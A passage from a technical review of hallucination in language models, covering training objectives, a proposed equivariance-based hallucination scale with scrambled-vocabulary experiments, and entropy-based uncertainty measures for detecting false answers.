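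Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MixCE*, tried to train models on both directions at once, by minimising

$$\eta\,H(p,q) + (1-\eta)\,H(q,p)$$

where $\eta$ sets the balance. They began with small artificial languages in which they knew exactly which word pairs were impossible. In one with a vocabulary of 20 words, based on web text, training on reverse KL divergence left impossible pairs with about a ninetieth of the probability that ordinary training gave them. But the model's average divergence from the true distribution was four times as large. Mixing the two directions usually gave a better overall fit than either alone.

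For real text, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reverse term with an approximation that does not require $p$. It multiplies the training signal from each real token by $\eta + (1-\eta)\,q(\text{token})$, so tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability count for more. This relies on their finding that GPT-2 assigns human text a higher average probability than its own samples, so favouring probable tokens should move the model towards human writing. The weights depend on the model's own probabilities, so the training includes no outside check on truth.

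The GPT-2 models they trained this way usually had worse perplexity but produced better text. On Wikipedia articles, the largest model had a perplexity of 23.4, compared with 18.2 after ordinary training, but its MAUVE score was 0.95 instead of 0.75. Human readers preferred its output in 135 judgements and the ordinary model's in 85, with 95 ties. On web text, its perplexity was only slightly worse, at 14.7 instead of 14.1, and readers again preferred it. That difference is still 0.05 bits per token, four times the largest per-token increase in loss in the table of mixtures. Nucleus sampling with a carefully chosen cutoff raised the ordinary models' automatic scores to about the same level. Zhang and colleagues say they do not know whether their method makes models more factual.

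### Evidence from trained models

The assumption that $p$ produces only truths fails for real training text, and where it fails, lowering the loss can encourage hallucination. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, read 300 headlines from a news dataset used to train summarisation models and found that 35% contained facts missing from the accompanying passage. One headline, for instance, listed Thursday as the day a Microsoft upgrade would be available, but no day appeared in the passage. A model that learns to predict "Thursday" in that headline will also add days to other headlines when their passages don't include one.

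The headlines with added facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and accounted for about 47% of the total loss. Training a model to reduce that total therefore strongly encourages it to learn to invent details. Kang and Hashimoto's remedy, loss truncation, starts with ordinary training so that the model learns from all the data. It then keeps a running estimate of the losses on recent examples and skips a fixed share of examples, those with the highest losses. Readers rated the resulting summaries as more factually accurate than those from the other methods tested, and about as accurate as the human-written headlines.

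This method deliberately gives up some coverage of real text. Kang and Hashimoto point out that a model that reproduces 90% of the data perfectly but never produces the remaining 10% has an infinite loss. Yet its total variation distance from the data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of texts, is only 0.1. If the missing 10% consists of invented details, leaving it out makes the model better.

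*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) is a more recent comparison of perplexity with factual accuracy. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence a model by capping each example's influence and adding random noise during training. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles with and without this protection, then had each version write articles from titles alone. They graded the generated articles with FActScore, using the original articles as the reference.

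| Version of GPT-J | Supported claims, science topics | Supported claims, AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 56.1% | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned with moderate privacy | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned with strict privacy | 53.5% | 31.6% |

The private versions made fewer supported claims than the version fine-tuned without privacy, yet their average perplexity was often lower. Perplexity also did not predict the FActScore of individual science articles. But Ramesh and colleagues appear to have measured perplexity on the generated articles, not on held-out human text. Their comparison is good evidence that a model can write fluent, predictable, false text, but it does not directly test the link between test loss and hallucination.

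The training curves from Ramesh and colleagues are more relevant to that question. Under strict privacy, the training loss fell steadily, but the model's final score on AI topics was slightly below that of GPT-J before fine-tuning. They caution that this drop may be statistical noise. Only 124 of the training articles were about AI, so the loss may have fallen mainly because the model got better at predicting the other articles.

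### What changes when the loss falls

Test loss can also fall without any change in which token a model considers most likely. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, separate the two effects by looking at the rank of the correct token. Let $p_e$ be the share of positions at which exactly $e$ other tokens are more probable than the correct one. Let $Q_e$ be the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token at those positions, $C$ the sum of all the $Q_e$, and $q_e = Q_e/C$. The loss is then exactly

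$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_e p_e\log_2 p_e}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_e p_e\log_2\frac{p_e}{q_e}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\log_2 C}_{\text{confidence}}$$

Error-entropy depends only on the correct token's rank. It is low when that rank is nearly always the same, which in a trained model is first. The other two terms depend on the probabilities.

Suppose a model always gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and the likelier token is correct half the time. The error-entropy is 1 bit, the self-alignment term is 0.32 bits and the confidence term is zero, so the loss is 1.32 bits. If the model changes its split to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss drops to 1.03 bits. But a program that always picks the likelier token still produces the same text, and one that samples from the model's probabilities is still right half the time.

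Yan and colleagues measured the three terms in 32 models whose sizes spanned five orders of magnitude. Only error-entropy fell reliably as models grew. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a smaller share in large ones, so in large models more of the loss depends on how the probability is spread. Across all models, size explained 86% of the variation in error-entropy on Wikipedia text, slightly more than the 84% it explained for the total loss. Error-entropy doesn't measure hallucination either, because the "correct" token is the one that came next in the text, whether or not the text is true.

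### Breadth and hallucination rate

To get a low test loss, a model must cover the full range of what people write, but it can keep its hallucination rate low by leaving out anything doubtful. Theorists study a related tension in a setting called language generation in the limit, which involves no probabilities. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as the true statements in some field. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must output an unrevealed string from that language.

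Earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that if the collection is countable, meaning that one can number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue forever and limit how often they occur. If $W_t$ is the set of steps up to time $t$ at which the algorithm outputs an incorrect string, its hallucination rate is at most $\beta$ when

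$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{|W_t|}{t} \le \beta$$

Breadth is the fraction of the language that the algorithm eventually outputs. An algorithm cannot guarantee more than one half, because the opponent may reveal the other half before the algorithm gets to it.

For countable collections, an algorithm can reach a breadth of one half and still make only finitely many errors, so there is no trade-off between the two. Limits do exist for some uncountable collections. For any error rate $\beta$ above zero and any breadth $\alpha$ up to one half, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which an algorithm can achieve both. No algorithm can get the error rate below $\beta$, even if it gives up all breadth, or get the breadth above $\alpha$, even if it makes errors at every step. Accepting more errors therefore does not allow more breadth in these collections. These limits are less relevant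 in practice, because any collection in which each language has a finite description, such as a computer program, is countable.

An algorithm in this setting can have a low hallucination rate because it repeats correct strings, much as the "yay" model does, even though a large share of the distinct strings it outputs are wrong. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove matching results for algorithms that must output a new string at every step. For these algorithms, the hallucination rate also limits the share of incorrect strings among everything the algorithm has produced.

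## The hallucination scale: cross-entropy for recovering a scrambled vocabulary

A model can have a low test loss and still write many falsehoods. Shibata (2023) proposed a different cross-entropy in *Theory of Hallucinations based on Equivariance*, and named it a hallucination scale in a January 2024 revision. A program swaps every symbol in a text for another, and the model has to recover the dictionary that reverses the swap. The scale is the cross-entropy between the true dictionary and the model's guess. Shibata expects models with low scores to hallucinate less.

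The tester creates the dictionary, so grading requires no facts about the world. But there is little evidence that the score is related to hallucination.

### From relationships to relabelling

Shibata assumes that models hallucinate because they misread relationships between things in the world, and sets other causes aside. These relationships don't depend on names. If everyone agreed to call apples "lemons" and lemons "apples", new texts would describe making cider from "lemons", and a careful reader could work out the switch. A model that has grasped the relationships should likewise cope when someone relabels its vocabulary consistently.

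The mathematical name for this property is equivariance. Let $G$ be the relabelling and $F$ the model's processing of a text. The model is equivariant if

$$F \circ G = G \circ F$$

Equivariance here means that relabelling the text and then processing it gives the same result as processing it first and then relabelling the output. Shibata compares this to a program that draws an outline around a face in a photograph, where rotating the photograph only rotates the outline.

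Language models work with token numbers, which are easy to relabel. In Shibata's example, a program converts "The apple is red and sweet" into numbers, with 3301 standing for "apple", and then the dictionary is lost. A solver that takes 3301 to mean "lemon" will probably read the numbers for "red" and "sweet" as "yellow" and "sour", which gives a coherent sentence with the wrong meaning. One sentence can't rule out this reading, but a longer text adds constraints, for instance if it says that cider is made from 3301. Shibata argues that only one dictionary fits a long enough text.

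An ordinary loss test hides much less from the model than Shibata's test does. It leaves the vocabulary intact and removes a single word, which the model has to predict. In "The apple is ___ and sweet", the model can fill the gap because "red" often follows "apple is". Shibata's test gives the model the complete text but hides what every symbol stands for, so the model has to use the relationships among all the symbols at once.

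### Scoring a guess at the dictionary

Let $y$ be the scrambled text, and let $d_1, \dots, d_K$ be the correct dictionary entries for an alphabet of $K$ symbols. The model writes the entries in order, and its score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln q(d_k \mid y, d_1 \dots d_{k-1})$$

The natural logarithm gives the score in nats instead of bits.

Suppose a language has only the letters a, b and t, and the scrambled text is "XYZ ZYX". If every word must be English, Y has to be a, but the text could be either "bat tab" or "tab bat". A good solver is certain about a, which adds nothing to the score. It gives X and Z a probability of 0.5 each of being b, which adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats. The symbol for t then follows by elimination, so the average over the three letters is $0.69/3 = 0.23$ nats. If the text continues with "ZYZ", that could be "tat" or "bab", but only "tat" is a word, so the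 score falls to zero.

### The experiments

Shibata worked with letters because learning a dictionary of words takes much more training. Shibata trained the smallest "efficient" version of T5, a Google model that converts one text into another, on 32,768 lines of CC-100, a collection of web text. Each line was reduced to 26 letters and a space and cut off at 512 characters. Shibata changed the substitution at every training step, so the model had to learn a general method instead of memorising one dictionary. After 189 passes through the data on a laptop, the training loss had fallen to about 0.26 nats.

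On a test paragraph, the model got 24 of the 27 entries right and confused a, b and s. It decoded "There is a cat on the table" as "there ib s cst on the tsale". This result is awkward for a theory of hallucination, because the errors look like spelling mistakes rather than the believable falsehoods that would come from reading "apple" as "lemon".

For the revised version, Shibata compared T5 models with 16, 30 and 60 million parameters, and training sets of 4,096 lines, eight times that number and sixteen times that number. Each text had a new substitution, and training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The loss $L$ fell approximately as a power of the number of parameters $N$, and as another power of the amount of training text $D$:

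$$L \approx aN^{-\alpha}, \qquad L \approx bD^{-\beta}$$

Each of these laws is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Shibata extended the lines and estimated that bringing the loss below 0.1 would take more than 2 billion parameters and about $6.3\times10^8$ tokens. A token here is a single character, since the token count equals 300 × 4,096 lines of 512 characters.

Both estimates reach far beyond the data. The larger model would have 33 times as many parameters as any Shibata tested, and the larger training set would be 19 times the size of the largest one tested. Each law's two constants were fitted to three points, which are too few to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

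### How good is a score of 0.1?

A model that picks each entry at random from 27 symbols scores $\ln 27 = 3.30$ nats. At 0.1 nats per entry, the typical probability of a correct entry is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, compared with 4% for random guessing. Over all 27 entries, the loss adds up to 2.7 nats, so the model gives the complete correct dictionary a probability of only about 7%.

Random guessing is also too easy a baseline to beat. In standard T5 training, the model sees the correct earlier entries when it predicts the next one. If it learns only that no symbol appears twice, it can eliminate the used ones and score $\ln(27!)/27 = 2.39$ nats without deciphering anything.

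The best possible score is often above zero. An English text of 200 characters typically lacks about four of the rarer letters, such as j, q, x and z. The scrambled text gives no evidence about which missing symbol stands for which letter, so $4! = 24$ dictionaries fit equally well, and even a perfect solver scores $\ln 24/27 = 0.12$ nats. More training can't lower the loss on such a text below this limit, although a power law predicts that the loss will keep falling forever. With two letters missing, as might happen in a text of 512 characters, the limit is 0.03 nats. These unavoidable errors don't affect decoding the text, because they involve only letters that don't occur in it.

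### Equivariance without understanding

One form of equivariance requires no learning. A transformer, the standard design for language models, looks up each token in a table of vectors, processes the vectors, and uses a second table to turn the result into probabilities. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) shows that renumbering the vocabulary and rearranging both tables to match leaves every probability unchanged. This is true even of an untrained transformer, so Shibata's claim must concern a model whose weights stay fixed while someone relabels its input.

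An ordinary model with fixed weights is not equivariant, because it has learned one vector for "apple" and a different one for "lemon". Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, built one that is. They gave every token a new random vector in each training text, keeping it the same throughout that text. The model could then use only the pattern of repetitions. It has to give "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability, since a consistent swap of letters turns one into the other. Formally, for every relabelling $\pi$,

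$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(\pi(x_1),\dots,\pi(x_n))$$

Such a model can still learn to predict text, because a long enough context reveals what the symbols stand for. Huang and colleagues proved that the average distance between its predictions and those of the true language model can fall below any $\epsilon$ once the context is longer than about

$$T \approx \frac{d}{\epsilon^4}$$

where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary, and the formula omits logarithmic factors. Their proof doesn't need the context to settle the whole dictionary. If two dictionaries remain equally plausible after a long text, then they have mostly been making similar predictions, and choosing wrongly between them costs little. This weakens the link between the hallucination scale and performance, since a solver can be unsure of the dictionary and still predict well.

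In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a lexinvariant model with 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 3.38 per character after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. That is a gap of 0.76 bits per character on top of the ordinary model's 1 bit, though they call the results almost comparable. The lexinvariant model was much better at deciphering. They trained a small additional network to recover the dictionary from the model's internal state, and this network identified the symbols in the last 100 characters of the texts with an average precision of 99.6%.

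They could also watch the guesses change. In one test, they replaced b with z throughout a short story about a man whose "zat" blows away in the wind. At first, b, c, h and m were all plausible readings of z. The later phrases "off zy wind" and "flew zackward" left only b.

A model with less than a tenth of the parameters in Shibata's extrapolation deciphered letters almost perfectly, though it trained on about 13 times as much text as Shibata estimated was necessary. Nothing suggests that this model would be nearly free of hallucinations. Recovering a letter dictionary depends mostly on spelling, for example on which letter is always followed by u, and a solver can learn spelling without learning facts about the world, such as whether lemons are sour.

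Recovering words is much harder. In the formula above, the sufficient context length grows in proportion to vocabulary size, so moving from 27 symbols to 10,000 words makes it about 370 times as long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap between the lexinvariant model and the ordinary one narrowed as the context grew, but far more slowly.

A deeper problem with treating equivariance as a cure for hallucination is that an equivariant model can't recall facts that its context doesn't supply. If someone asks a word-level lexinvariant model for the capital of Australia, it must give "Canberra" exactly the same probability as "Sydney", "banana" and every other word that has not yet appeared, because it has no fixed knowledge of any word. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is impractical because the context would have to supply all the words and knowledge it needs. An ordinary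 model can recall facts only because it treats some labels as special, which breaks equivariance.

A weaker version of Shibata's proposal still holds. A good model should know the usual labels and also be able to work out new ones. Even then, deciphering doesn't supply missing facts. A model could recover every word of a scrambled biography and still not know the subject's birthday if the text doesn't give it, because the date can't be inferred from how birthdays relate to other things.

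### Scrambled words in large models

Recent models can decipher invented words surprisingly well. In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) replaced the content words in 150 passages with invented ones, so that "A boy walked into a store" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe". They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate each passage, then to give an English meaning for every invented word. The second task is close to a word-level version of Shibata's test.

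They scored each translation by its similarity to the original, using a program that represents meaning as a list of numbers. The average score was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between the translations and other passages of the same kind. Some of this success came from memory, as with the extract from *Great Expectations*, which scored 0.99. But in a smaller set of matched passages, the model scored 0.61 on unpublished student essays and 0.69 on texts from its training data, a difference that was not statistically significant.

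The task was easier than Shibata's in one respect, because the passages kept their grammatical words, word endings, punctuation and numbers. Lupyan and Yang report that base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can't do the task at all, that models trained to follow instructions but not to reason do it badly, and that only reasoning models succeed. A word-level score would therefore depend heavily on whether a model can work through a puzzle step by step, which is different from how well it has absorbed relationships during training.

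A model can decipher a scrambled text and invent details in the same answer. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a scrambled sports report published that day. The scrambling left the numbers 88 and 884 intact, and the model used these and the grammar to work out that the report was about American football and a one-year contract worth $12 million. But it replaced the Steelers with the Giants and the Dolphins with the Eagles. In a passage on American law, it recovered the rule that federal law overrides state law, but changed an example about hearing aids into one about cigarettes. The researchers never saw any model recover the hearing aids.

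In these examples the models got the relationships right but the particulars wrong. One translation had a football team giving a player a contract, but named the wrong team. We would expect such errors if names with similar roles are nearly interchangeable in a text. They are a problem for Shibata's assumption because false names and dates are among the most familiar hallucinations. A single clue can help a great deal. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands" in a scrambled question about whether a Dutch breakfast meat was safe to eat raw, OpenAI's o3 translated the question almost correctly, though it changed pork to beef.

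These wrong details are not quite hallucinations in the ordinary sense, though. The text didn't contain enough information to identify the Steelers, and in the larger study Lupyan and Yang told the models to be specific instead of writing "something" or "someone". A model that guesses when told to be specific might abstain when a user asks a normal question.

### Scrambled names in games and code

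Other researchers have changed the names in a task while leaving its logic intact. A model that relied only on relationships would do equally well with any set of names. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language and a sequence of five moves, then asked for the resulting position. The table gives the percentage of positions the models got exactly right.

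| Model | Original names | Random strings | "term1", "term2" and so on | Unrelated English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The strongest model's performance dropped least in relative terms, which fits the idea that better models depend less on particular labels. All four models did worst with unrelated English words, probably because the ordinary meaning of a word like "chair" conflicts with its role in the game. Familiar subject matter can also mislead a model when the names are intact. In a farming game whose rules left out a restriction that common sense would suggest, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated the restriction and applied it because of its familiarity with how such games usually work.

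Random strings gave much worse results in another game. In *Lomekwi* (2026), Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu had Claude Opus 4.8 open a series of locked doors by finding keys or building a machine. They compared three ways of naming the objects, with 40 games for each. Claude won 26 games when the names were single letters and 24 when they were pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand". It won none when they were random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", because it lost track of the names and tried to use objects that didn't exist.

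The nonsense words barely affected the number of wins but greatly changed what the model wrote. It invented a fantasy setting with a "rune-sphere" and a "wardbane", and in some games it made up victory messages. With single letters, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues found no such inventions. Two sets of names can therefore give similar success rates and very different amounts of hallucination, so a score based on how well a model copes with relabelling could miss the difference. The failure with random strings has little to do with relationships either, because a model splits such a string into several tokens that it must copy exactly, which is harder than swapping one token for another.

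The closest support for Shibata comes from computer code, where renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of 96 solutions to programming contest problems. When the researchers replaced the variable names with confusing rows of similar characters, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 68.7% for GPT-4o and from 80.2% to 56.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. Accuracy also fell in most, but not all, of their other comparisons.

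They then gave the programs new inputs, so that the correct outputs changed, and counted how often a model gave the old output. GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with the confusing ones and twice with misleading ones. Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names can trigger memorised answers. In these cases, relying on particular labels apparently did lead to wrong answers. But the counts are small, and DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on these problems.

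A model that can't recover the meaning of renamed code may describe the code literally instead of inventing a meaning. When Le and colleagues removed the names from a program for the game Minesweeper, GPT-4o no longer recognised the game and described the code line by line. It failed to decipher the program, but its description was unhelpful rather than invented. Whether poor deciphering leads to hallucination depends partly on whether the model guesses, which the hallucination scale does not measure.

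### An experiment that could validate the scale

Shibata did not count any hallucinations and left comparing the scale with hallucination rates to later work. Measuring both in models of different sizes would not show whether they are connected, because larger models are better at most things and the two measures could improve together for unrelated reasons.

A better experiment would vary equivariance while holding size and training text constant. Huang and colleagues showed how to do this by giving random vectors to a fifth of the tokens in each text and learned vectors to the rest. Their model was somewhat more likely to improve than to get worse on a range of reasoning and retrieval tasks, but they did not measure hallucination. An experimenter could train several models with different shares of random vectors and score each on word dictionaries, counting only words that occur in the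 scrambled text.

The same models would then answer two sets of questions, and the experimenter would record abstentions separately. The first set would cover relationships stated in a passage the model can read, and the second would cover invented facts that the experimenter had planted in the training text a known number of times. If Shibata is right, models with better dictionary scores should give fewer false answers to the first set, even when their test losses are equal. The second set would show whether the random vectors had damaged recall, which could raise the overall hallucination rate and hide any benefit.

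A second comparison would test cause and effect more directly by training one copy of an existing model to decipher scrambled text and another on the same text unscrambled, then asking both ordinary questions. If the first copy became much better at deciphering but hallucinated just as often, the scale would be measuring deciphering skill rather than hallucination.

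## Entropy and mutual information computed from a model's own answers

The hallucination scale only works on text that a tester has scrambled. Other measures work on ordinary answers and need no answer key. Some use the probabilities a model assigns as it writes, and others use how much its answers vary across repeats of the same question. All of them rely on a model's tendency to spread its probability over several options when it lacks the answer.

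Researchers usually judge such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1 if the answers are correctly labeled as true or false, though the labels are sometimes wrong.

### Token entropy

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probability distribution for the next token. It costs almost nothing, because the model has to produce these probabilities anyway. Adding up the uncertainty over an answer would penalise long answers, so most methods take an average. Length-normalised entropy samples $M$ answers, divides the negative log-probability of each answer $a_m$ by its number of tokens $T_m$, and averages the results:

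$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\frac{1}{T_m}\log_2 q(a_m)\right)$$

With a single answer, this is the logarithm of that answer's perplexity, so the two rank answers identically.

Averaging entropy over an answer's tokens can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose an answer has eight tokens, seven with an entropy of 0.1 bits and one, a birth year, with 3 bits. The mean is 0.46 bits, the same as if every token had 0.46 bits. Token entropy also rises when the model's probability is spread over several wordings of the same fact. An answer about Australia's capital might begin with "Canberra", "The" or "It", and this choice doesn't affect whether the answer is true.

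Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, measured how often this leads to false alarms. They divided 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, which they call entities, and labelled each one true or false. For instance, in "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is right and the place is wrong. About 15% of the entities were false. The researchers then ran the biographies through 17 other models and computed five uncertainty scores from the probabilities those models gave to ChatGPT's words.

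With Llama3-8B as the reader, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.57. At its best threshold it caught 86% of the false entities, but only 17% of the entities it flagged were false, so it must have flagged about three-quarters of all entities. The best of the five scores, Focus, had an AUROC of 0.78. It uses only names and other keywords, corrects for how rare each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier tokens. It caught 66% of the false entities, and 38% of those it flagged were false. The choice of score mattered more than the model's family or size.

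The position of the errors helps explain the false alarms. Only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six, yet a writer has the most choice of words at the start of a sentence. The 17 models were reading another model's text, so the study does not show how well token entropy would work on their own answers.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, the method Farquhar and colleagues use to detect arbitrary errors, removes differences in wording. A program samples several answers to one question, and a language model compares them in pairs. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, so "She was born in 1867" and "Her year of birth was 1867" count as one answer. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large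 Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give the formula for groups $C_1, C_2, \dots$ as

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log_2 P(C_i)$$

apart from the base of the logarithm. $P(C_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the meaning shared by group $i$. If the program has no access to probabilities, it can use the share of sampled answers in each group.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Then

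$$SE = -0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten answers differ, the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten give the same date, the entropy is 0 bits, whether that date is right or wrong.

The method takes a lot of computation. Ten samples take ten times as much generation as one, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 checks. The test for grouping answers can also be too strict. "He was born in Lyon" entails "He was born in France", but the second doesn't entail the first, so two compatible answers can end up in different groups and raise the entropy.

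According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than token-level confidence in the original experiments, both on short questions and on longer texts. Withholding high-entropy answers also raised the accuracy of the rest.

Later researchers have tried to handle the case of ten identical answers by using the model's raw scores. A model first gives each token a number called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the conversion discards the logits' overall level. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that this level contains information about uncertainty. They group answers by meaning in the same way but score the groups from the logits, and report better detection on several benchmarks.

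Li and colleagues doubt that any single score can catch every type of hallucination, so they combine several. For each score, they count how many of $n$ questions that the model answers reliably have a value at least as high as the new question's. If that number is $r$, the p-value is

$$\frac{1+r}{1+n}$$

If four of 99 reliable questions score at least as high as the question being checked, the p-value is 0.05. Using p-values puts scores with different units on one scale. The program flags the question if any of its p-values is small enough, with a stricter cutoff because it tests several at once. The method needs correct answers to some questions in advance, but not to the one it is checking.

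### When several answers are right

High entropy can also mean that a question has many good answers. A well-informed model asked to name a French city could give ten different answers, which would produce the maximum semantic entropy. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the model's knowledge.

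One way to separate them is to test whether seeing one answer changes the next. Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues took this approach in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). A program adds an earlier answer to the prompt and asks the question again. If the model knows the range of right answers, the added answer should make little difference. If it is guessing, it may adopt the suggestion. Mutual information measures this dependence between a first answer $A_1$ and a second answer $A_2$:

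$$I(A_1;A_2) = \sum_{a_1,a_2} p(a_1,a_2)\log_2\frac{p(a_1,a_2)}{p(a_1)\,p(a_2)}$$

Suppose a model is asked to name one of *Good Omens*'s two authors, and it answers Terry Pratchett half the time and Neil Gaiman half the time, regardless of which name the prompt already contains. The entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. Now suppose it guesses the birthplace of an obscure poet, splitting evenly between two towns overall but repeating whichever town the prompt mentions 90% of the time. The entropy is again 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

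Mutual information can also be high when a model's answers are correct. If the prompt contains one author of *Good Omens* and the model names the other 90% of the time, perhaps because it tends not to repeat the prompt, the mutual information is again 0.53 bits. A model that readily agrees with suggestions could cause a false alarm too. Because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either answer, a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero.

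Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *REAL Sampling*, instead estimate how uncertain a perfect model would be. Their example is a film's screenwriter. Only a few names can be right, so if a model spreads its probability over many, it lacks knowledge. At the beginning of a new sentence, the same spread is harmless. The two distributions can look alike, so the researchers compare models of different sizes trained on the same text. Average entropy falls as models grow, and they extend the curve for each context to a model of unlimited size:

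$$H(s) = z + b\left(\frac{a_{0.5}}{x^{0.5}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k}{x^k}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters, $x$ is a rescaled version of $s$, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $x$ grows, the expression in brackets approaches zero, leaving $z$, the asymptotic entropy. The residual entropy $R$ is the model's entropy minus $z$. For a model with an entropy of 3 bits, the residual is 2.5 bits if the curve levels off at 0.5, which is a warning sign, but 0.1 bits if it levels off at 2.9.

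Running a whole family of models on each prompt would be slow, so Chang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter network to predict the curve from the context. They use its estimate to adjust nucleus sampling, keeping the most probable tokens up to a total probability of $e^{-R/T}$, where $R$ is the residual in nats and a larger $T$ allows more variety. At $T=1$, they keep every token if the residual is zero, but only the tokens in the top 14% of the probability if it is 2 nats.

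Under ideal conditions, this cutoff removes every wrong token. Let $g$ be the total probability the model gives to right tokens, and assume that these are its most probable tokens and have the right proportions among themselves. Their average negative log-probability is then $z - \ln g$. Every wrong token is less probable than every right one, so its negative log-probability is at least that large. The model's entropy is the average over all tokens, which gives

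$$H \ge z - \ln g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{-R} \le g$$

With $T=1$, the cutoff therefore falls before the first wrong token. Real models do not meet these conditions exactly. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that even an infinitely large model might learn the wrong distribution, and that their small network cannot determine how many screenwriters each film has. The network mostly learns that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low where a specific name comes next.

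The gains in detection were modest. Chang and colleagues trained a classifier on three datasets of true and false statements and averaged its accuracy and precision–recall scores. Adding residual entropy to perplexity raised the average from 0.444 to 0.454. Adding residual and asymptotic entropies to six perplexity and entropy features from a large and a small model raised it from 0.511 to 0.527. When human raters compared the sampling method with ordinary nucleus sampling, they preferred its output overall in 29.5% of cases and the ordinary output in 17%. For factual accuracy alone, they preferred its output in 26% of cases and the ordinary output in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

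### Scores from a single answer

Several recent methods try to match semantic entropy without sampling repeatedly. The simplest is the entropy production rate of Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*. Commercial services often reveal only the 15 or 20 most probable tokens at each step, so the method averages the entropy contributed by the top $K$:

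$$EPR_K = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}\log_2 p_{k,t}$$

where $p_{k,t}$ is the probability of the $k$-th likeliest token at step $t$, and $T$ is now the number of tokens in the answer. Little is missing from this sum. In one model, the median probability of all the tokens outside the top ten was below 0.0001.

Across four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, the entropy score's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 0.63 to 0.68 on WebQuestions. SelfCheckGPT, which compares ten sampled answers, scored 0.70 to 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.59 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. It took at least ten seconds per answer, whereas computing the entropy score took less than a thousandth of a second. Moslonka and colleagues then used labelled TriviaQA answers to learn a weight for each rank, and added the highest value each rank reached in the answer so that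 a single uncertain token could affect the score. These changes raised the AUROC to 0.82 to 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.65 to 0.73 on WebQuestions.

Another test used 50 questions about an 81-page financial report, asked with and without the relevant pages. The unweighted score distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.91. This tested for missing context rather than false answers, but it suggests that a system could use the score to trigger a search for more documents. The method also flagged uncertainty about style, especially at the beginning of an answer.

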